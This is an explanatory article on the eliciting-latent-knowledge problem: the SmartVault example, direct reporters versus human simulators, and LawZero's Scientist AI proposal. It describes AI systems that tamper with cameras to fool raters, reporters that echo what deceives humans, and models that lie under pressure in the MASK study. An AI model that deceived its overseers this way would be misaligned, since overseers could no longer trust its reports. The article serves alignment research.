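# Does training an AI to infer the truth behind human statements make it report its own beliefs, or simulate human judgement?

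## What are a direct reporter and a human simulator?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It arises when a system has learned things about the world that its developers cannot check. When asked a question, such a system could state what its own model of the world implies, or what a person would conclude from the evidence that people can see. The two answers are usually the same, and a developer who has only the answers cannot tell which kind of system produced them.

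In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, set out the problem in the form that researchers still use. Their contrast between a direct reporter and a human simulator appears in current work such as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing language models for stricter oversight. It also bears on a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and LawZero, the nonprofit he created, to train an AI to explain why people say the things they say and to infer along the way whether those things are true. Whether such an AI would report its own beliefs or only reproduce human judgement is an ELK question.

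### The SmartVault

The standard example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, devices that move or switch things to stop a thief. No human knows how to work them all, so an AI does it. A learned model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of this predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then compares many candidate sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage has the highest predicted rating.

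This design works without anyone having to understand the actions, which makes it attractive but also vulnerable. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the thief has left. The predicted footage would look perfect, so the raters would approve it and the search would pick that plan. More cameras and more careful raters would help for a while, but a good enough search may get around those too. Christiano and colleagues also dislike the idea of continually adding sensors to guard against the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

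In this story, the predictor already has the information that would expose the plan. It forecast the footage correctly, which it could do only because something in its computation kept track of the tampering. In that sense, it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't have a formal definition of knowledge, but they give informal tests. For instance, some feature of the computation should correlate reliably with the fact in question, and that correlation should be part of the reason the model predicts well.

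They propose attaching a second component, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. For example, raters could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter answers no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

The reporter also needs training, which requires someone to supply correct answers. The obvious approach is to train it only on scenes that people can fully follow, where a weak AI controls the actuators and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly in scenes that people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. But they worry that a quite different reporter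 would do just as well in the same training.

### Two reporters, one training record

A *direct reporter* states what the model itself believes (Christiano and colleagues call it the "direct translator"). A *human simulator* states what a human would conclude from the evidence the human can see. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on its early 2022 contest for solutions, illustrates the difference with two scenes that produce the same camera image. Here are those two scenes, along with two thefts that are easier to catch. In each case, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

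| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture badly | A diamond, with visible signs of tampering | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | A diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

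As long as the predictor understands at least as much as the raters, the two reporters give different answers only where the raters are wrong. Nobody can reliably label those cases, and they are the reason for wanting a reporter. With a human simulator, the search would keep favouring plans that fool people, because the simulator's answers would fool them too.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the name *evaluation simulator* for an answerer that predicts the verdict of whatever process checks its answers, human or not. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. On code that the engineer judges correctly, "is this correct?" and "would the engineer call this correct?" have the same answer. The answers differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. A better engineer,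 or a second AI as checker, would catch more bugs, so the answers would differ on less code, but they would still differ on some unless the checker never erred.

### The same problem in terms of probability

A *latent variable* influences what we observe but is not observed itself. Friedl and colleagues give Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A variable is always latent *for someone*. In ELK, the relevant variables are latent for the people asking the questions, and the AI may or may not be able to observe them.

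Reasoning about latent variables usually follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a human guarding the vault thinks beforehand that there is a 98% chance the diamond will be safe, a 1.5% chance that a thief will take it in plain view, and a 0.5% chance that a thief will take it and fake the picture. These are the guard's *prior* probabilities. The footage then shows a diamond. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, which here is about 1 for "safe", 0 for "taken in plain view" and 1 for "taken, with a faked picture". Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* probabilities. The guard's posterior for "safe" is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.005), or about 99.5%.

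The predictor has the same footage and list of actions as the guard, but it can also predict what those actions do. Suppose that, from the actions alone, it assigns 2% to "safe", 1% to open theft and 97% to theft with a faked picture. The image of the diamond rules out open theft, so the probability of "safe" becomes 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.97), or about 2%. The guard and the predictor both apply the rule correctly, but to different models of the world. A direct reporter uses the predictor's 2% and answers "no". A human simulator computes the guard's 99.5% and answers "yes".

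Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with their own Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow means that the probabilities of one variable depend on the value of another. The predictor takes the first part of the footage and the actions as given, computes joint probabilities for all the other variables, and uses them to predict the rest of the footage.

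The human's net has different variables from the predictor's. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A direct reporter works out what the human *should* believe by going through the points, finding the diamond, and setting the human's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the early footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, then infers the rest of the human's net as a human would after watching, which gives what the human *would* believe.

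A formula in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* puts the human's side compactly:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the human observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what one would observe if s took place. The human works out how probable each s is, given that O(s) = ω, and uses those probabilities to answer q. Two courses of events that look the same on camera get the same answer, however good the human's reasoning. The human simulator computes this function. A direct reporter keeps the Answer step, which encodes the meaning of the question, but applies it to a translation of the predictor's own posterior.

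Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. They argue that a messy network will probably do something like this kind of inference at least some of the time, and that it would be odd for a training method to work on messy networks but fail on a clean one.

### Why good answers do not choose between them

Rewarding correct-looking answers cannot separate two reporters that give the same answers, and Bayes' rule shows how complete the tie is. Write R for the direct reporter, S for the human simulator and D for the training answers:

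P(R | D) / P(S | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | S)] × [P(R) / P(S)]

If people labelled every training scene correctly, both reporters fit the data equally well, so the first bracket equals 1 and the odds are the same after training as before. More scenes of the same kind would not change them.

The choice between the reporters then depends on the prior, which is commonly set by *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify a model and, given the model, the data. Each extra bit halves the probability. The data take the same number of bits under either reporter, so the prior favors whichever reporter takes fewer bits to specify. Christiano and colleagues describe predictors for which translation is not the simpler job, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Actual training uses gradient descent instead of this calculation, adjusting a network's weights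 step by step to reduce its error, or *loss*. The two reporters have identical loss, and Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If a rater is fooled during training and marks a stolen diamond as safe, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores well, while the direct reporter answers truthfully and is penalised. Suppose, for illustration, that each reporter gives its usual answer 99% of the time and the opposite answer 1% of the time. Each such mistake then multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by 99. Ten mistakes give the simulator an advantage of about 66 bits, which the direct reporter could offset only if its description were that much shorter. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside to show that the problem remains without them, but anyone who trains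 on real human answers has to deal with these errors too.

### What "worst case" means

So far this shows only that training *could* produce a human simulator, but under ARC's method that is enough to reject a proposal. The method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the people answer questions. The builder then says which reporter should emerge in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad one that could emerge instead. If the builder cannot show that the breaker's story is implausible, the builder must abandon the strategy and find another.

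The story only has to be plausible. In his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, Christiano says he is looking for algorithms for which nobody can tell *any* plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. His first example is a system much like the SmartVault. He thought camera hacking was likely eventually but far from certain, and its plausibility was enough for him to give up on plain human ratings and look for something else.

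Christiano and colleagues only allow the breaker to propose cases in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Disputes about borderline cases do not count, which is why the example concerns something as plain as a diamond in a room. The method of theft can be as obscure as the breaker likes. In the discussion below ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra noted that the question would still be fair if a robber used technology no human could follow, even with the AI's help, because anybody can understand that the diamond is gone.

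ARC holds proposals to this standard mainly because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. The standard is also practical, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail takes much less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. The contest gives some idea of how demanding the game is. ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had listed up to then, and ARC published new counterexamples to the winning ideas along with the results.

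A common objection is that the failure stories involve networks learning things no real network would learn, such as an atom-by-atom simulation of physics. Christiano replies in *My research methodology* that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble these simple ones, and that he would not trust a technique on complicated thinking if it failed on simple thinking. His reply is a good reason to doubt any claim that a method is *guaranteed* to produce a direct reporter, but it is little evidence about how often the method would produce one. A strategy can lose the game and still work on every system anyone builds, and finding out whether it does requires experiments or an argument about what training tends to find.

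### Honesty and truthfulness

A direct reporter can still be wrong. If the thief's trick deceives the predictor as well as the raters, the direct reporter will say that the diamond is on the pedestal. That answer is honest, because it is what the model believes, but it is not truthful, because it is false. Evans's *Truthful and honest AI* illustrates the difference with a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says that the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes.

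Friedl and colleagues turn this into definitions. An answer is truthful if the variable really has the stated value. It is honest if no other value is more probable under the system's own model, given what the system observes. Any system that has beliefs to report can be honest, but it may not always be able to give a truthful answer, because no system knows everything. They also prove that feedback based only on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee that the system is honest.

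*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to be less honest. The study first put models under pressure to misstate a fact, for example in the role of someone writing a misleading press statement, and then asked about the same fact neutrally. If the neutral answer stayed consistent when the question was repeated, the study treated it as the model's belief and counted a contradiction under pressure as a lie. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe early 2025.

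A test built this way would miss a human simulator. The simulator gives the human verdict when asked neutrally and may well give the same verdict under pressure. The test would then record the human verdict as the simulator's belief and count the simulator as honest. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Catching the simulator would require comparing its answers with something inside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses this comparison to define dishonesty. Where researchers can read off what a system internally "believes", the system is dishonest if it asserts the contrary and incompetent if it fails to form accurate beliefs.

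LawZero's researchers use "honest" in a somewhat different sense. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor honest if its probabilities approximate the Bayesian posterior and are not influenced by the effects its answers might have. Such a predictor can still be wrong if its data or prior is poor. It would learn from records that a particular source made a particular claim, and would have to explain each record using latent variables, including one for whether the claim is true. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that asking about such variables directly would reveal what the AI really thinks, rather than what a human would say. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless acknowledge that their design does not fully resolve ELK.

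The SmartVault's reporter learned by matching human judgements, and a human simulator matches them perfectly. The kind of AI LawZero proposes would also learn mostly from what people have said, but it would have to explain why they said it instead of imitating them. Would that difference make it a direct reporter rather than a human simulator?

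## How is a model trained to explain statements instead of repeating them?

LawZero's proposed system, the Scientist AI, would learn mostly from the same kind of text as a language model, but presented as records of who said what. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but an AI can learn from the fact that he made it without adopting it.

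### How the proposal developed

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) proposed an AI that would keep many possible explanations of its data instead of settling on one. Each explanation, or hypothesis, could be a computer program of any length, with a prior that favored shorter programs. The AI would reject any action that a plausible hypothesis predicted would cause major harm. Bengio contrasted this with a language model, which mimics the distribution of its training text. His proposed AI could read every theory people have written down, including conspiracy theories, and would drop those the data contradicted.

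Later that year, Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues simulated a related safety method in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), but only in toy settings where they could calculate the posterior exactly.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published in February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued that efforts to build general-purpose agents, which plan and act on their own, could lead to people losing control of them. They proposed the Scientist AI as a non-agentic alternative. Bengio launched LawZero that June with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to *How to keep AI in check?* in the Canadian publication Be Giant.

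In his talk on ELK, Bengio described a step he then called "truthification", in which the system's developers would separate facts from things people have merely said. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues call this step *contextualization* and set out formal requirements for the rest of the design.

### From raw text to records

The design works with statements, which are sentences that assert something true or false about the world. Each statement names a yes/no variable. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not statements, but adding context can turn them into statements such as "Yoshua said hello" and "Yoshua prefers red to other colors."

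Contextualization turns raw data into statements of this kind and marks each one as either a factual observation or a *communication act*. A factual observation, written in *factual syntax*, gives a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven result. A communication act records what a named source said, where, and when, without implying that the claim is true.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence from the Flat Earth Society, whose members believe that gravity is really the upward motion of a flat Earth:

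1. The raw text says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s².
2. Contextualization produces a communication act, which says that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025. The record is true whatever the shape of the Earth.
3. The claim itself becomes a hidden variable, the *truth latent*. It appears in factual syntax as a hypothesis, without a value.
4. The trained model estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be negligible, because the claim fits so badly with the rest of the data.

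Factual syntax thus covers both facts that the developers supply and hypotheses that the model must assess. Writing a hypothesis in this syntax is not evidence that it is true. It only shows that the question is about the world rather than about what somebody said.

The default is strict, and in his talk Bengio counted even claims in scientific papers, like tweets, as communication acts. This caution is reasonable because if a false claim goes into the data as a verified fact, the posterior treats it as certain, and no amount of contrary evidence can correct it. When a true claim goes in as a communication act, the model loses some information but can still infer from other records that the claim is true.

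The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but astronomers inferred it from many observations, and it is not a direct measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories should be treated as communication acts, so that the system need not accept the current consensus. They also allow designers to give some scientific statements factual status, so someone has to decide how much settled science the system should treat as beyond doubt.

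### The training target

The central component is the *SAI Predictor*, written Q. It takes a statement y, along with any context x, and returns an estimate of the probability that y is true. In LawZero's example, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. The number that Q should return is the posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior over causal models. Each causal model is in effect a program that specifies how every variable depends on its causes and on chance. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior and suggest one that favors shorter programs, much as in the 2024 proposal. The records then shift probability towards the causal models that best account for them.

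D_n stays fixed during a training run, so the target does too. More computation can bring Q closer to P_n but cannot correct P_n's mistakes.

The training objective, J, measures how far Q is from this target. J(Q) must be zero if Q equals P_n on every query, and greater than zero otherwise. Such an objective is hard to design because nobody can compute P_n for a dataset of any realistic size, so developers can't check Q's answers against the correct ones. Bengio and colleagues state the properties J must have, but they don't give a formula for it.

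They describe training as removing inconsistencies. Suppose a Predictor gives a 30% chance that it rained in Montreal yesterday, a 95% chance that the weather office would report rain if it had rained, and a 1% chance that it would if it hadn't. These numbers imply a probability of about 29% that the office reported rain (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.01). If the same Predictor answers 60% when asked directly about the report, at least one of its numbers must change. A Predictor can be consistent and still wrong, so J also has to tie Q to the records and the prior.

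J must also not reward Q for anything that happens in the world because of Q's answers, and developers must not use such effects to choose between versions of Q. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and can make the prediction come true by playing badly. Developers may add later observations of these effects to a larger dataset, but only for a new training run.

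### The Explainer and the truth latent

A second learned component, the *Explainer*, proposes hidden statements that might help explain a record or answer a query. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns the probability that each statement is true.

During training, the Explainer proposes hidden statements, which no record states outright, to the Predictor. Q must give each one a probability, which training can then adjust according to how well the statement helps account for the data. Without a further constraint, the Explainer might explain every claim by the speaker's habits and motives and never propose a statement about whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues rule this out with Requirement 4.6, under which the Explainer must include "x is true" among the hidden statements whenever a query involves a source asserting x. It can add others, such as what the source believed or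 wanted.

In his talk, Bengio gave a practical reason for always including the truth latent. Few data are certain enough to be written in factual syntax, so the model would otherwise get little training on that syntax. Including the latent makes the model estimate whether each attributed claim was true, as well as whether someone made it.

Bengio and colleagues do not write out the calculation for a single claim, but it would look something like this:

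P(A wrote x) = Σ_t Σ_z P(T = t) × P(z | T = t) × P(A wrote x | T = t, z)

All of these probabilities take the rest of the data as given, together with what the record says about the source, place and date. The terms have the following meanings:

- T is the truth latent, which is 1 if x is true and 0 if it is false. P(T = t) is the probability of each value before the model takes this record into account.
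- z stands for the other causes, such as the source's beliefs, motives and audience. P(z | T = t) allows them to depend on the truth, since people often believe things because they are true.
- P(A wrote x | T = t, z) is the probability that this source would write x, given both the truth and the other causes.

The two sums add up every combination of t and z. The weather example was the same calculation with the other causes left out.

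To apply this to the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, suppose that only two things affect whether its authors write a claim: whether it is true and whether they are committed to a flat Earth. Using invented numbers, say the model gives the claim a 0.01% chance of being true and the authors a 99% chance of being committed, whether or not it is true. Committed authors would have an 80% chance of writing the claim in either case. Uncommitted authors would have a 30% chance of writing it if it was true and a 0.1% chance if it was false.

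The probability of seeing the sentence in the FAQ is then 79.5% if the claim is true (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.3) and 79.2% if it is false (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.001). The authors' commitment explains the sentence almost completely, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the sentence raises the odds that the claim is true by less than half a percent. The weather office's report is much more informative, because the office would rarely report rain on a dry day. One such report raises the probability of rain from 30% to about 98%.

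The same numbers show which records would train the truth latent most. If the model raises its probability of rain by one percentage point, the weather report becomes 0.94 percentage points more probable. The same change for the flat-Earth claim makes the FAQ's sentence only about 0.003 percentage points more probable. So if training rewards the model for making the observed records probable, the weather report has a strong effect on its truth latent, while the FAQ has very little effect on its own. Requirement 4.6 guarantees only that the truth latent plays some part in the explanation, however small.

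### Sampling explanations at run time

The formula has just two hidden variables, but a real query could involve any statement that language can express, which gives too many combinations to sum. The Explainer's other role is to make the sum manageable by proposing a small set of relevant statements. Q samples whether each one is true, then answers the query based on those results. The system repeats this with other sets and averages the answers.

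Bengio and colleagues compare the neural network's direct answer to fast, intuitive thinking, and its answer with the Explainer's help to slow, deliberate reasoning. In their example, the network is asked whether a mathematical conjecture follows from certain axioms. It might be unsure when answering directly, but if the Explainer proposes a good proof sketch, the network can judge the steps and become more confident. The system can also show the user this sketch to explain its answer.

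Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator. They accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. The method therefore depends heavily on the Predictor, which assigns a probability to every hidden statement the Explainer proposes.

### Two questions about the same claim

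A user can ask the trained system in factual syntax whether the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², or use a communication act to ask whether the Flat Earth Society would say so. With the numbers above, the answers would be about 0.01% and 79%, and both could be correct.

Bengio said in his talk that a model asked the second kind of question would answer as a language model does, with what a person would write. Someone could even use such questions to build an agent, by writing a program that repeatedly queries the model about what an agent would do next and then does it. Developers can avoid this by excluding such questions. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only factual queries, and none about how agents would behave. Without the second restriction, a user could present "what would an expert chemist do to make an illegal drug?" as a factual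 query.

A language model's basic training teaches it to predict the next word from the words so far, which does not separate whether a statement is true from whether someone is likely to write it. After "The Earth is", the word "flat" might be improbable in a textbook and very probable on the Flat Earth Society's website. The model may well learn something about the shape of the Earth because this helps it predict text, but next-word training does not set aside a variable for that shape.

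Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. Without later correction, a model trained on the raw text would begin to repeat the claim. Training the Scientist AI on contextualized records of the same pages would mainly improve its model of the people who write them.

That protection depends on the model inferring that the pages have a common cause. In the flat-Earth calculation, one record barely changes the odds, but a thousand treated as independent evidence would multiply them by about 43. The claim would still be improbable, at roughly 0.4%, but more records could make it look likely. A model that explains all the pages by the same committed community would hardly change its estimate after the first few. Attribution gives the model the information it needs to make this connection, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

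Contextualization need not make the system worse at predicting text. Bengio and colleagues argue that it only adds information to the raw data, and they describe a way to recover next-word predictions. For the opening "The Earth is", one can define a statement that is true if the next word is "flat", and a similar statement for every other possible next word. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements then give the distribution that a language model would produce. In principle, a Scientist AI could therefore predict text as well as a language model with the same network architecture, data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an engineering requirement and have not tested whether current training methods can meet it.

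### What exists so far

Much of the rest of the design also consists of requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualized data must look like but provide no finished algorithm for producing them, although Bengio wants to apply the process to all the data that frontier models learn from. They accept that the process may introduce occasional errors. They assume, without proof, that with enough training Q will come close to P_n on nearly all the queries it receives in use. The data must be informative enough for the posterior to settle on a good causal model, and must not have been selected to steer the system's behaviour.

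The Predictor must learn only from contextualized data. This rules out the cheapest way to build it, which is to train an existing language model further, because such a model has already learned from huge amounts of raw text in which facts, mistakes and lies all look alike. LawZero instead plans to start from a network with random weights. Fornasiere and colleagues also favor this choice because a random network is very unlikely to have coherent goals. It makes the project expensive, though, because the Predictor must learn language from scratch. Bengio and colleagues still see a use for experiments that fine-tune a language model with the new objective and data. The resulting model would not meet the full specification, but the experiments could provide evidence on whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

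LawZero had not reported a trained prototype of the Scientist AI by early December 2026. In late November, its *Research* page listed the non-technical overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, the February 2025 paper, and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The experiment did not involve a Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

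## Why might explaining statements lead a model to report its own beliefs?

Nobody has a trained Scientist AI to question, so the case that it would be a direct reporter depends on what training is likely to find. Requirement 4.6 puts a variable named "x is true" into every explanation of a claim x. Bengio and colleagues argue that good explanations will rely heavily on these variables, and that each one will mean what its name says. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a hidden variable could be very useful for predicting what people say and still stand for something other than the truth of x.

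### Facts as shared causes

Bengio and colleagues state the first point as Assumption 4.10, *factual latent dominance*. They expect that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will include hidden facts about the world, and that those facts will be central to the explanation. These models can also contain variables for what people said.

One reason is that the world causes most human beliefs, and beliefs lead people to say things. People who say it is raining in Montreal mostly say so because it is raining. A model that includes the rain as a cause should therefore predict their statements better than one that takes each statement as a starting point. Bengio and colleagues note that psychology and the social sciences also explain behavior by hypothesizing causes. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath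 without acting like one.

Another reason is that one fact can help explain several statements. For example, "compound C has property P" might help explain a journal article, a safety warning and a customer's complaint. A model made only of statements has to account for each of these separately. LawZero makes the similar but more general point that a system cannot predict well with reasonable efficiency by memorizing a list of facts, so it has to learn general principles, such as Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration.

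### Twenty reports and one hidden variable

A small calculation shows how many bits a model can save by using the shared cause of several reports to predict them. Suppose twenty sources each give a yes/no report on the same question, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Eighteen say yes and two say no. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, so the better a model predicts the reports, the fewer bits they take.

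A model without a shared cause might treat each report as a separate coin flip. Each report then has a probability of 1/2 and takes one bit to encode, for a total of 20 bits.

A model with one shared hidden variable spends one bit on whether the answer is yes or no. If it is yes, each of the 18 agreeing reports has a probability of 0.9 and costs 0.152 bits, while each of the two dissenting reports has a probability of 0.1 and costs 3.322 bits:

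1 + (18 × 0.152) + (2 × 3.322) ≈ 10.4 bits

The exact calculation also includes the case where the true answer is "no" and eighteen sources were wrong, but this is too improbable to change the total noticeably. The shared variable saves about 9.6 bits, which makes the reports nearly 800 times more probable than if each were a coin flip. This doesn't require an unusually accurate set of reports, since sources that are right 90% of the time get 18 out of 20 right on average.

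The second model is more complicated because it has to specify that the reports share a cause and how reliable the sources are, but it only has to do this once. If this took 1,000 extra bits, the second model would give a shorter total description after about 104 questions like this one, and a dataset the size of the internet contains far more than that.

A model that used weighted coins would still need the shared hidden variable. If each coin came up "yes" 90% of the time, encoding the twenty reports would take only 9.4 bits. But most of the sources might say no on the next question, so the model would have to record which way the coins were weighted for each question. That takes one bit per question, and this bit is the shared hidden variable.

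So it is worth positing a hidden variable that made the eighteen sources agree, but the calculation does not show what that variable is. The numbers would be the same if it were the truth, a rumor that had reached every source, or a judgement that people tend to share.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, points out that a system that only observes cannot deduce the correct causal model without some initial causal assumptions. One commenter accepts this but replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another.

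Bengio and colleagues adopt the first of these assumptions by ruling out causal models in which a cause has a later timestamp than its effect. They acknowledge that some causal directions will stay undecided. For example, a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds fits the data exactly as well as the reverse. The assumption about causal language is also reasonable, but it relies on human judgement about causes, so it is not enough on its own for a system that should infer the truth despite human mistakes.

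### Facts limit one another

When two people contradict each other, it is true that each of them made their claim, but the claims cannot both be true. Bengio and colleagues argue that this gives facts an advantage in explaining data, because settling one fact affects many others.

Suppose three travelers, each right 90% of the time, make one claim each. The first says town A is north of town B, the second says B is north of C, and the third says C is north of A. The dataset can include all three records without conflict. If every north–south order of the towns was equally likely beforehand, each claim considered alone would have a 90% chance of being true. But the three claims can't all be true, and accounting for this lowers each probability to about 63%.

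Suppose a survey establishes that A is north of B and B is north of C. The third claim must be false, and that traveler's other claims become a little less credible. A single measurement can therefore change the probabilities of claims about different subjects.

LawZero wants training to enforce this kind of agreement. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which studies whether current language models already have it, describes the goal using the law of total probability. The Predictor should give the same probability when it answers directly as when it averages over the hidden statements the Explainer proposes. Otherwise, its answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. Bengio and colleagues add that the training objective would penalize an explanation that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion, because it would violate these constraints.

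### The advantage of reasoning about the truth

Bengio gave a less technical version of the argument in April 2026, in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that current language models probably represent what is true, because this is useful to them, and then distort it in their answers. Bengio agreed, and said he assumes that reasoning about the actual properties of the world gives "a very strong edge" in making predictions, even when the reasoner is uncertain. This assumption is part of his argument that training will produce latent variables that tend towards the AI's actual beliefs.

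On this view, the Scientist AI need not contain more knowledge than a language model of the same size. Its advantage is that people can access its knowledge by asking questions. In his written summary of the interview, Wiblin says that current models may represent truths internally, but that they answer questions as some persona would.

The size of the advantage depends on the subject. Knowing the weather helps a model predict a weather office's reports. Knowing the shape of the Earth hardly helps it predict what the Flat Earth Society will say, so the model can get the shape right only by learning it from other records. The argument is therefore strongest for subjects on which what at least some sources say depends on the facts, and weak where this is true of none.

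### How a variable gets its meaning

Bengio and colleagues rely on *semantic anchoring* (Remark 4.7) to show that the latent "x is true" will represent whether x is actually true. They expect the model to learn the meaning of a truth latent from the many related records that the latent helps to explain.

In the record "the manufacturer said that the drug is safe," the words "the drug is safe" state the manufacturer's claim and also name the truth latent. Bengio and colleagues argue that a neural network compresses the data best by learning one shared representation for both uses, although it could learn two unrelated ones.

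The latent also has to fit with everything else that bears on the claim. Suppose that the variable named "the drug is safe" came to mean that the drug is on sale. The two usually go together, so the wrong meaning would fit many records, but it would cause trouble elsewhere:

- **Contradictions:** A doctor's report that the drug causes liver failure conflicts with the claim that it is safe, but not with the claim that it is on sale.
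- **Entailments:** If the drug is safe, few patients should end up in hospital because of it. Nothing like this follows from its being on sale.
- **Paraphrases and translations:** "The drug does no serious harm" and a French leaflet that calls it *sans danger* should get nearly the same probability as the original sentence.
- **Measurements:** Blood tests from a trial can show that a drug is safe years before anybody sells it.

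A wrong meaning needs extra bits to encode each record that it predicts worse than the intended meaning does. If the intended meaning gives a record a probability of 90% and the wrong meaning gives it 10%, the wrong meaning needs about 3.2 more bits. A hundred independent records like this would add about 317 bits. The wrong meaning could be preferred only if it saved at least as many bits elsewhere, by being simpler to specify or by predicting other records better. Bengio and colleagues describe the extra bits as a penalty that a divergent meaning has to "earn back".

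This is a good argument against meanings such as "on sale", which differ from the intended meaning in thousands of places. It is weaker against a meaning that nearly always gives the same predictions as the intended one, because the penalty comes only from records on which the two differ. Bengio and colleagues rightly claim only that a wrongly interpreted latent will *generally* fail to fit all the related evidence. Where the anchoring is weak, they want the system to express uncertainty or decline to answer.

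### Questions that never came up in training

In the original ELK problem, the predictor's hidden variables have no names. The developers do not know which part of the network represents the diamond, or whether any single part does. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that the Scientist AI partly avoids this problem because each latent variable has a sentence as its name. Someone who wants to know about the diamond can write a sentence about it.

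That sentence may never have appeared in the training data, but Bengio and colleagues expect the model to understand it because language is *compositional*, which means that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. A model that has learned a thousand subjects, a thousand predicates and how to combine them can understand a million simple sentences. The model could learn "diamond", "pedestal" and "fake" from thousands of unrelated records, then estimate the probability that the diamond on the pedestal is a fake.

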